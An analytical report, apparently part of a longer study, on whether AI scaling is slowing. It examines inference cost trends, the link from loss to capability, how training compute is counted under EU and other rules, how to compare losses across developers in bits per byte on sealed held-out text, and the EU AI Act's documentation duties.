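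Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. Ord read slopes off a few points on charts with the numbers removed from the compute axis. He did find a version with relative figures, so this objection applies mainly to the absolute amounts. The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at far smaller scales. Doubling Ord's slope would cut his figure of 10,000 to 100 and his figure of one million to 1,000.

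Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. After allowing for the price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. This answers Ord on the cost of abilities that models already have, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of new ones.

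In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord complains that the well-known graphs of growing task horizons omit what the work cost, and he finds moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the ratio of AI spending to the cost of a human doing the same task, measured at each model's 50 per cent horizon, had not risen across successive frontier models. It also found that horizons still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

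### How steady is the link from loss to capability?

Claim (b) is possible because loss averages over all tokens, while a task may depend on a few of them, or on getting many steps right in a row. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on each step completes 8 per cent of such tasks, and one with 99 per cent accuracy completes 61 per cent. That improvement might barely lower the loss. Loss may also fall on tokens that don't matter to the task, without improving performance on it.

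The direct fits by Krajewski and colleagues suggest that the link is steady for base models trained in fixed proportions. The best evidence that it holds after reinforcement learning comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, in which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess because they could control both stages of training. For a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute, pretraining loss predicted final performance well. The reward curves also grew steeper roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. If the same is true of language, pretraining loss partly determines how much a developer gains from later training, and the objection to disclosing it is much weaker. However, chess is narrow and has fixed rules, and nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

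Pretraining could still matter if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce reliably what its base model already produced occasionally, a prominent view described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026). Base models often catch up with the versions trained with reinforcement learning when given many attempts at each problem. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this view only in part. After training on mathematics, models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts.

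Their results also show how loss can fail to predict capability. Training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems shifted the scores of the Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. The two models' loss figures would probably not have predicted this. Loss seems to be a good guide to capability within one family of models, one training recipe and one kind of task, but a poor guide across them.

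### The extra figures that claim (b) requires

By Ord's slopes, a 30-point rise on a benchmark could come from ten times the inference compute or a hundred times the reinforcement-learning compute. It could also come from a better base model. To separate these causes, an outsider needs the compute used in each training stage, scores at several points during the reinforcement-learning run, and the inference compute per task behind each score.

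All three are harder to standardise than loss. To measure loss, a developer runs the model once over a text and averages its prediction error. This requires no grader, time limit or effort setting. Developers split text into tokens differently, but they compute the same kind of quantity.

Reporting compute by training stage requires a rule for what to count, and synthetic data makes that rule harder to set. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote the small model's training text.

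Reinforcement-learning curves lack a common unit on either axis. Meta counts compute in training steps, but steps differ in size. One step covered 8,192 attempts at problems in the runs of Cheng and colleagues, and 768 in the basic set-up of Khatri and colleagues. On the vertical axis, a pass rate of 0.6 on one company's private problems can't be compared with 0.6 on another's. A public set of problems would make pass rates comparable until developers began training on it.

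Inference compute per task depends on how long the developer lets the model think, how many copies work in parallel and how large the task is. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a human would charge, which separates using more compute on the same task from taking on a larger one. But this requires estimating the human cost of every task, and the price a company charges may not follow the compute it uses.

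Developers could avoid many of these problems by comparing only their own models. A company would run its previous model and its new one on the same unpublished tasks, with the same grader and at the same few compute budgets, and publish the scores with each model's pretraining loss. The results would not rank companies against one another, which claim (b) does not require.

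## How should training compute be counted so that two developers' figures can be compared?

A developer can compare its own runs under almost any consistent counting rule, but comparing two developers' figures requires a common rule, because there is more than one reasonable way to count operations and to decide which of them belong to a model. The most detailed official rule is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, so developers have to know whether their models exceed that threshold. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

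### One run, counted twice

The annex describes two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N·L·H·U

*N* is the number of chips (in the 2022 formula, it was the number of parameters), *L* is the time they ran in seconds, *H* is one chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved.

The architecture-based method starts from the model:

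C ≈ 6·P·D

This is the earlier 6*ND* rule, with *P* instead of *N* for the number of parameters. *D* is still the number of training tokens, and repeated text counts every time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

Suppose a fictional developer carries out Run X on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The hardware-based method gives

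100,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and the developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives

6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Real figures rarely match this well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. With the exponent of −0.15 from the 2022 formula, an error of that size shifts the predicted reducible loss by about 5 per cent. A developer that switched methods between two models could therefore create a small bend in its own scaling curve.

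### Where each formula goes wrong

*U* is the weakest input to the hardware-based method. Erben and colleagues put typical values for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, which would put Run X anywhere from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation also has two meanings. Erben and colleagues mean the speed at which the model processes tokens, as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be above 90 per cent. In its annex, the Commission asks for the average "GPU utilisation" without defining it. A developer that entered 95 per cent for Run X would report 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2.7 times the correct figure.

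*H* depends on the number format. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 989 trillion is the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. If Run X used 8-bit numbers and reached 35 per cent of the 8-bit peak, a developer that used the 16-bit speed for *H* would report only half of its operations. The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever the format. The same principle appears in *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. Counting this way suits scaling evidence fairly well, since Erben and colleagues report that lower precision makes only a marginal difference to performance when the operation count is the same.

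The architecture-based formula overstates compute for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters and offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. If Run X's model used only 150 billion of its 1.5 trillion parameters on each token, the run would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula would overstate that figure tenfold. This would make the forecast for reducible loss 29 per cent too low. If the developer's previous model was dense, the new one would then appear to show a severe slowdown even if it had performed as expected. Erben and colleagues avoid this error by counting only the active parameters.

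The formula also leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate the tokens in a long text to one another. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The difference of about 6 per cent is too small to matter for most purposes, but the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations only if they change the total by less than 5 per cent.

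The better method depends on the purpose. The Forum calls the formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method to regulators, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But a scaling law for pretraining requires pretraining compute to be counted separately from other stages. The formula can assign operations to each stage of training, while chip logs cannot easily separate two techniques that run on the same chips at the same time.

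### What the guidelines include and leave out

The Commission's general rule is that developers of a model at or near the systemic-risk threshold should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 such samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model from the parameters of earlier models, it also counts the compute used to train them. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule would cover both the training and the attempts the model generates for it.

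The definition for smaller models is narrower and counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. Two official figures from the same company may therefore measure different things, since a large model's figure can include the compute used to generate synthetic data while a small model's does not.

The annex also lists compute that developers need not count. One entry involves distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent" model. Another involves reward models, separate models that score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

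| Compute left out | How this can make a model look more efficient |
|---|---|
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | A better training method seems to have cost nothing |
| Training of a parent model used for distillation | The small model shows only the cost of its own run |
| Training of reward models | Reinforcement learning looks cheaper than it was |
| Generation of publicly accessible synthetic data | A developer can remove the cost by publishing the data |
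| Evaluations | If the developer uses test scores to choose among versions, the chosen one carries none of the cost of testing |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | The run seems to have needed less chip time than it did |

Distillation probably distorts comparisons most. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI staff wrote with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its parent's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the parent. If the developer of Run X distilled its model into a smaller one with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, it would report a tenth of Run X's compute for a model that might be nearly as good. An outsider who didn't know that the small model depended on the large one could mistake this for a breakthrough in training methods, or for proof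 that scale no longer matters. But one parent can have many distilled models, so adding its compute to each model's total would count it many times. A developer could avoid both omitting the parent's compute and counting it repeatedly by naming the parent and giving its compute on a separate line.

The exemption for public data creates a moderate loophole. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining it, and calls this a relatively extreme case. If a developer with the same ratio published its synthetic data, its counted compute for pretraining and data generation would fall by a fifth, although the model would be identical.

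Leaving out experiments is easier to defend, because the operations in a failed experiment do not lower the final model's loss and so do not belong on the horizontal axis of a scaling curve. But they should be counted in what progress costs, which claim (c) is about. A company may get steady returns from each final run while spending more and more on the research that makes those runs possible.

### The same developer under four definitions

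The figures below are invented and are in units of 10^26 FLOP. In them, Run X's developer has also used compute for the rest of a typical project.

| Item | Amount | European Commission | SB 53 | Former federal order | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Private synthetic data | 0.4 | yes | not named | no | not named |
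| Reward models | 0.1 | no | not named | no | not named |
| Abandoned first attempt | 0.6 | no | not named | no | no |
| Other experiments | 2.0 | no | not named | no | no |
| **Total that the definition clearly covers** | **6.3 spent** | **3.6** | **3.2** | **3.2** | **3.2** |

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, simply added pretraining and post-training compute. Epoch AI notes that the order left out compute used to generate synthetic data, and that Epoch AI's own estimates do too.

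In this example the four definitions give similar totals, all above 10^26 FLOP. The totals would differ more for a developer that relied heavily on synthetic data, and could also differ for a model assembled from others. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would add all ten and report 10^26 FLOP.

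Two shortcuts that make sense for regulators would remove information that outsiders need. Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute. In the example, the whole post-training stage is 16 per cent of the 3.2 total, so its size could go unrecorded. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that a developer with several post-trained versions of one base model report only the best of them in each six-month period. This could omit versions that differ in reinforcement-learning compute, and comparing those versions would show how much that stage adds.

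Poor records of post-training compute already lead to conflicting estimates. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute, based on chip-hours, while Epoch AI puts it at about 20 per cent. Without an operation count for each stage, an outsider can't tell which figure is more accurate.

### A definition for scaling evidence

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use legal thresholds to detect models that may be risky and deserve a closer look, through notification and then evaluation. A rough total is enough for that. The Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It notes that developers may have to estimate before training ends, and expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties.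 If Run X's developer reports 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the true figure may lie between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26, both far above the EU's threshold.

The same margin is too wide for a scaling curve. Suppose a developer reports ten times as much compute for its new model as for its old one. If both figures can be off by 30 per cent, the true increase may be from 5.4 to 18.6 times, and the law would predict a fall in reducible loss of 22 to 35 per cent. That range is too wide to reveal the mild slowdown considered earlier, in which the exponent drops to −0.12. After a run, the developer knows how many tokens the model processed and how many parameters were active, so it has little need for such a wide margin.

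A second weakness of every definition in the table is that it adds up operations from different stages, which do not have the same effect. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, but by the scaling law 10 per cent more pretraining would have cut reducible loss by only about 1.4 per cent. Plotting the two models' capability against their total training compute would therefore wrongly suggest that a small increase in scale caused the whole gain.

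The Commission's list of inclusions is the best starting point of the four, because it covers private synthetic data and discarded samples. To serve as scaling evidence, it needs to become an itemised bill instead of a total:

- **For claim (a),** whether loss falls as the law predicts, the figure should be pretraining compute alone. The developer should calculate it from active parameters and tokens, include the extra work for long texts, and leave out operations that it repeats to save memory. This is close to the quantity in the published scaling laws.
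- **For claim (b),** whether lower loss still brings more capability, the developer should add separate lines for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (including the attempts that the model generates), reward models and synthetic data, whether or not the data is public. It should also name any parent model and give its compute.
- **For claim (c),** whether developers are running short of money or chips, the most useful figure is total chip-hours, including experiments and abandoned runs. Here the hardware-based method is the better one, because it captures everything that ran on the developer's own machines.

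A breakdown of training compute by stage needs rules for techniques that span two stages, and Erben and colleagues warn that new training methods keep blurring the boundaries. For example, a developer that moves synthetic data from post-training into pretraining would shift compute from one category to another without changing the total. Outsiders could still follow the change if the developer kept the same categories from one model to the next and recalculated the previous model's breakdown whenever it had to change them.

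## Can different developers' losses be compared on the same held-out text?

A common rule for counting compute makes the horizontal axis of a scaling curve comparable between developers, but loss, on the vertical axis, needs a common rule too. If one company reports a loss of 1.90 and another reports 2.00, the company with the lower loss could still have the worse model. The two companies probably measured loss on different texts, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. They probably also used different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, so each loss is an average over different units.

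### Bits per byte

A tokeniser that cuts text into longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Researchers get around this by dividing the loss by a quantity that depends only on the text. Computers store text in bytes, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three. The conversion is

bits per byte = (loss in nats ÷ ln 2) ÷ bytes per token

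A researcher who tests two models on the same text may get losses in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms. Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, in nats | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Loss per token, in bits | 2.741 | 2.885 |
| Bytes per token | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Bits per byte | 0.653 | 0.627 |

Model B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. If the text is 19.32 million bytes long, Model A makes 4.6 million predictions with a total loss of 8.74 million nats, while Model B makes 4.2 million predictions with a total loss of 8.40 million nats.

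A compression program guided by a model's predictions could store the text in roughly as many bits as the model's total loss, measured in bits. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so Model A would shrink this text to 8.2 per cent of its size and Model B to 7.8 per cent. Some researchers publish this percentage, called the compression rate, instead of bits per byte.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenisers, treats bits per byte as directly comparable because the byte count is the same whichever tokeniser a model uses. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, each prediction needs log₂ *V* bits, so the score is log₂ *V* divided by the bytes per token. A larger vocabulary raises both numbers, but not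 in proportion. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each gave untrained models scores that differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two, which are the ones that matter for comparing finished models, so the proof doesn't rule it out. But the proof means that a score belongs to a model together with its tokeniser, so a developer that changes its tokeniser between generations should report that as a change of recipe.

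The objection is stronger when two models are almost equal. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 models that had trained on the same documents and differed mainly in their tokenisers. Bits per byte hardly predicted the models' scores on four benchmarks, and the strongest correlation was −0.30, on school mathematics problems. However, the models were so similar that their benchmark scores varied little more than they would by chance. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) compared 80 models of very different sizes and found that better compression was strongly associated with higher scores on the MMLU exam questions. A 1 per cent gap in bits per byte between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence about which is more useful, but a steady fall over several generations is much better evidence of progress.

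### Paloma and its successors

The most detailed attempt at a common test text is Paloma (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), built at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. It contains about 124 million tokens of English and code from 16 sources, divided into 546 domains such as a single Reddit forum, an academic field or a programming language. The team aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain so that rare kinds of text would get their own reliable scores.

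Under Paloma's rules, researchers should also remove any test text from their training data, keep the order of training data the same, and choose samples large enough for every domain. They should feed the text to every model in the same way. They should use one tokeniser for all models where they can, and otherwise compare losses in bits per byte.

Two developers who both report a loss "on academic papers" could be reporting results on very different text. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with one billion parameters each that differed only in their training text. One of them, trained on filtered web pages, had a perplexity of 14 (a loss of about 2.6) on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 (a loss of about 12.9) on another that overlapped with it. The second collection kept a lot of typesetting code, which the filters had probably removed from the web pages.

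Most of Paloma's successors are smaller or use newer text, and the newer text is the more important change. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a validation set of 18,523 documents from the training of OLMo 3, an open model. Many of these documents come from the same sources as Paloma. Uncheatable Eval (2024) began with papers, code and news that were one or two weeks old, and Tan and colleagues' version of July 2026 has 14 categories with 500 documents each. LLM-Compressive's *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression* collected new data every month from 2017 to 2024.

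In the July 2026 results, loss depended heavily on the type of text. Google's Gemma-4-31B compressed C++ code to 3.16 per cent of its size and English fiction to 9.17 per cent, or about 0.25 and 0.73 bits per byte. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, so they would look low beside a loss on ordinary prose even if the models were equally good. Rankings also changed with the text, as Gemma-4-31B did better than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B on average but worse on mathematics papers.

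None of these tests covers the models at the centre of the scaling dispute. In late November 2026, Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* listed open models with up to about 49 billion parameters and none of the closed frontier models.

### An average can hide a change

Even on a common text, a single average may hide a slowdown. Suppose half of the test text is code and half is prose. Between two generations, a developer's loss on code falls from 0.40 to 0.32 bits per byte, while its loss on prose stays at 0.70. The average falls from 0.55 to 0.51, or 7 per cent, which looks like healthy progress even though there was none on prose.

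Held and colleagues used their 255 models to develop a way to measure such differences. They divide the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a reference text and fit a power law to that ratio as compute grows:

G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ)

*F* is training compute, γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. As models grow, the gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

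On exam questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed as compute increased. With one training collection, the loss on humanities was 29 per cent higher than on science and mathematics at 10^18 FLOP, and within 5 per cent at 10^20. On written English from different countries, some gaps widened. With each tenfold increase in compute, the loss on Canadian English moved about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent closer to the loss on American English, but the loss on Nigerian English moved 0.3 to 0.8 per cent further from it. With one training collection, models had a higher loss on Singaporean than on Nigerian English until about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and a lower loss after that. The regions that gained most had more English speakers online.

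These effects may not carry over to frontier models, since the largest run used about a millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The fitted law also has no term for irreducible loss. If one kind of text is inherently less predictable, its loss will level off sooner and seem to scale more slowly, even if its reducible loss shrinks at the same rate. But when Magnusson and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they also found uneven progress, with loss typically falling about twice as fast on the most improved domain as on the least improved one.

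Whoever runs a common test should therefore publish a score for each domain and fix the weights of any average in advance. Otherwise a developer or critic could choose the weights after seeing the results.

### Different scores from the same model and text

Two testers can get different scores for the same model on the same text. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a public contest to train the best language model that would fit into 16 megabytes, and scored entries in bits per byte on one shared text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the entries. The usual method cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no context at the start of each block. Some entrants used overlapping blocks, which gave the model 960 earlier tokens before each scored prediction. This lowered the score by 0.032, or 2.6 per cent of the starting score, with no change to the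 model. For comparison, ten times more compute lowered total loss by about 4 per cent in the earlier invented example.

Document length can also change the ranking. Tan and colleagues found that RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, whose internal design differs from that of most chatbots, had a slightly lower loss than Qwen3-8B near the start of scientific papers. Qwen3-8B was clearly ahead 16 to 32 kilobytes in. A test on short documents would therefore favour some designs.

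Limiting the text by number of tokens also causes a problem, because models with different tokenisers are then scored on different amounts of text. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) scored a fixed number of tokens per language in its main test, so it had to run a separate test on common text. *Uncheatable Eval* shortens each document until it has at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenisers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which tests models of nineteenth-century Polish, uses the simpler method of giving every model the same stretches of text and dividing total bits by total bytes.

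The specification must therefore fix the passages, how much earlier text the model gets, and the treatment of special tokens that stand for no text, such as end-of-document markers. Some error remains because a model could usually produce the same text from several sequences of tokens, while bits per byte counts only the one the tokeniser chose. According to studies that Magnusson and colleagues cite, this typically changes the result by less than 0.5 per cent.

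### Test text in the training data

Test text is hard to keep out of training data once it is online. Anyone who has collected web data since Paloma's release in 2023 may have copied parts of it. In the OpenAI contest, Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored entries because their scores were low enough to suggest such a leak.

To keep test text out of the training data, Magnusson and colleagues search the data for paragraphs that match the test text and delete every document that contains one. This removed between 0.002 and 2.8 per cent of documents, depending on the collection. They don't apply the method to code, where short lines often recur, and they advise caution in using it for commercial models because it tends to remove long, often quoted documents that a useful model should know, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech.

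Outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether held-out text leaked into its training data. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tried two common tests on US central bank documents from 2000 to 2026. These tests look for text in which the model assigns unusually high probability even to the least likely tokens. The scores separated documents by period and type, but not by whether the model had trained on them. The team could check this only because the training data of one model, OLMo-2, can be searched for exact matches.

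Searching training data for test text is fairly simple for anyone with access to the data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) counts how many of a test document's 50-character passages appear in the training data. It labels the document clean if fewer than 20 per cent do and dirty if at least 80 per cent do. An exact search like this would miss a translation or a paraphrase. If a company keeps its training data private, only that company can run the search.

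### Text that goes out of date

Using new text avoids much of the leakage problem but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Gemma-4-31B's average compression rate was 6.00 per cent on the July 2026 text and 6.29 per cent on the leaderboard in late November. The model had not become worse, so the text or its preparation must have changed. This 5 per cent relative increase is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute in the invented example.

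The shift was similar for other models. About twenty models appear both in the paper's main table and on the leaderboard, and their average rates were all roughly 3 to 5 per cent higher on the leaderboard. A tester could therefore correct for the shift by scoring the same group of old models on each new text and using the average change to link the two scales. But the correction would be uncertain by up to about 1 per cent, a quarter of the gain from tenfold compute. It would be better to score a developer's old and new models on the same text every time.

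Even then, the older model may be at a disadvantage. Arunkumar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models get worse at predicting text the longer after their training period it appeared. If a developer tests a two-year-old model and a new one on last month's news, part of the difference will reflect the age of the training data. Knowing the stated cutoff helps only a little, because some of the training data may end earlier. The central bank text in OLMo-2's training data ended in November 2022, about a year before the cutoff its developer gives for the whole model. The test should include some text that dates less quickly, such as fiction or mathematics, with the loss on that text reported separately.

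### Finished products, images and hidden probabilities

Losses should be compared on base models rather than the post-trained models that customers use, because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked models through reinforcement learning and found that they assigned steadily lower probability to their own earlier solutions to mathematics problems, whether those solutions were right or wrong. This does not directly show how post-training affects loss on human writing, but it is a reason not to compare base models with post-trained ones. *Uncheatable Eval* and *Wieszcz-XIX* test only base models.

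Base models are often unavailable, though. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) could not include the base version of Microsoft's Phi-4 in a comparison because Microsoft had withheld it over safety concerns. Developers also sometimes mix post-training material into late pretraining, which makes it less clear where pretraining ends. A common rule could require developers to use the version saved at the end of pretraining and disclose any such material.

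Many models now take images and audio as well as text. A tester can still measure their loss on plain text, but some of their training compute went into other material. Suppose a third of the training tokens are images and do not help the model predict text. By the 2022 formula, the reducible loss on text would be about 8 per cent higher than if all the tokens were text. A developer that added images between two generations would appear to have lower returns to scale, so it should report how many tokens of each kind it used. LLM-Compressive also tests how well models compress images and audio, but those scores would not measure a text-only developer's progress.

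The last obstacle is that commercial chatbot interfaces often return only the generated text or probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, which is not enough to calculate loss. Magnusson and colleagues note that an earlier test suite, HELM, depended on commercial interfaces that may not remain reproducible. Tests of finished products avoid this obstacle. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) renews its test sets and includes closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but its results can't replace the loss of a base model.

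### A sealed text

These problems suggest that a neutral body should keep the test text secret until each test and then replace it. A large share of the text would need to be unpublished, such as commissioned articles, licensed archives and code from private projects, because developers also collect recent web pages. This material costs money. It may also represent ordinary writing less well, so the test should include some very recent public text for comparison.

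A test could run as follows.

1. The body publishes the rules, the list of domains and their weights. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text later.
2. The developer finishes pretraining, saves the base model and publishes a fingerprint of that too. It can no longer swap in a different model without anyone being able to find out.
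3. The base model, the developer's previous base model and the smaller runs with the same recipe all go through the same section of the text. The scoring program does not let the models learn from the text as they go, which some entrants in the OpenAI contest did within its rules.
4. The developer searches its training data for the text and reports any matches. The body drops the matching documents and recalculates all the scores.
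5. The body publishes bits per byte and bytes per token for each domain, with an error range. It retires that section of the text and eventually releases it, so that others can check the work.

Developers finish their models at different times, so the body would need a stock of text to draw a new section from for each test. It could score a few open models on every section to see whether some sections were harder than others.

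Scoring the models would take negligible compute. Scoring Run X's dense 1.5-trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or a millionth of its training compute. Producing good text would be the main expense, and the sample would have to be large enough to limit random error. Magnusson and colleagues found that the random error in perplexity shrank steadily as the sample grew, and chose a target of a million tokens per source. They warn that they extrapolated this from one collection of web pages, and that a domain made up of books might contain only a few dozen documents. The body could estimate the error by repeatedly recalculating the score from random selections of documents.

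### Who could run the test?

The main choice is whether the developer gets the text or the body gets the model.

| Arrangement | What the developer exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer scores a public text itself | Only the scores | The text may be in its training data |
| The body releases a secret text and the developer returns the scores within hours | Only the scores | Outsiders must trust that it ran the scoring program honestly |
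| The body sends the text to an interface for the base model | Token probabilities on that text | The developer can record the text, and detailed probabilities could help a rival imitate the model |
| The body runs the model on machines it controls | The model's parameters | A leak would be extremely costly to the developer |

A university group or a non-profit could write the text and the scoring program, since Magnusson and colleagues and Tan and colleagues have already done most of this work in public, but such groups have no way to get closed developers to take part. An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum could probably persuade its members, but those members would have influence over a test of their own progress. A government testing institute is the most plausible body to hold a closed model's parameters or visit the developer's premises, if it and the developer can agree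 on legal and security terms.

The timed release is the most practical of the four for regular use. The developer discloses very little beyond the figures the public needs, and the fingerprint lets an inspector rerun the same model later. It would be sensible to keep the fourth arrangement for disputed results. The first is still worth doing in the meantime, because a developer can already run Paloma or the current *Uncheatable Eval* text on its base models and publish the result next to that of its own preferred test.

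## What must developers document under the EU AI Act, and who can see it?

Few developers voluntarily publish their compute and losses, so outsiders depend largely on what the law makes developers write down. The EU's AI Act probably has the widest reach of any such law now in force. Its documentation rules apply to general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a language model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute, so the rules cover many models far below the frontier.

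### Four duties, one of them public

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four duties:

1. Write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and hand it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and to national authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
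3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training-content summary has to be public. Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation must cover the model's architecture, training process, the data used for training, testing and validation, computing resources and energy consumption.

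Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, do not have to write this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can still download such a model and measure its loss, but they can't learn its training compute or token count unless the developer publishes them.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, specifies how precise the figures should be. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, one of the Code's three chapters, requires a signatory to complete the Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the market. The signatory must update the record when something relevant changes and keep old versions until ten years after the model's market release. A company that hasn't signed must still satisfy Annex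 XI but may use another format.

### The figures on the form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies how much detail each kind of reader gets. These are the fields that bear on scaling:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Data points for training, testing and validation | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
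| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
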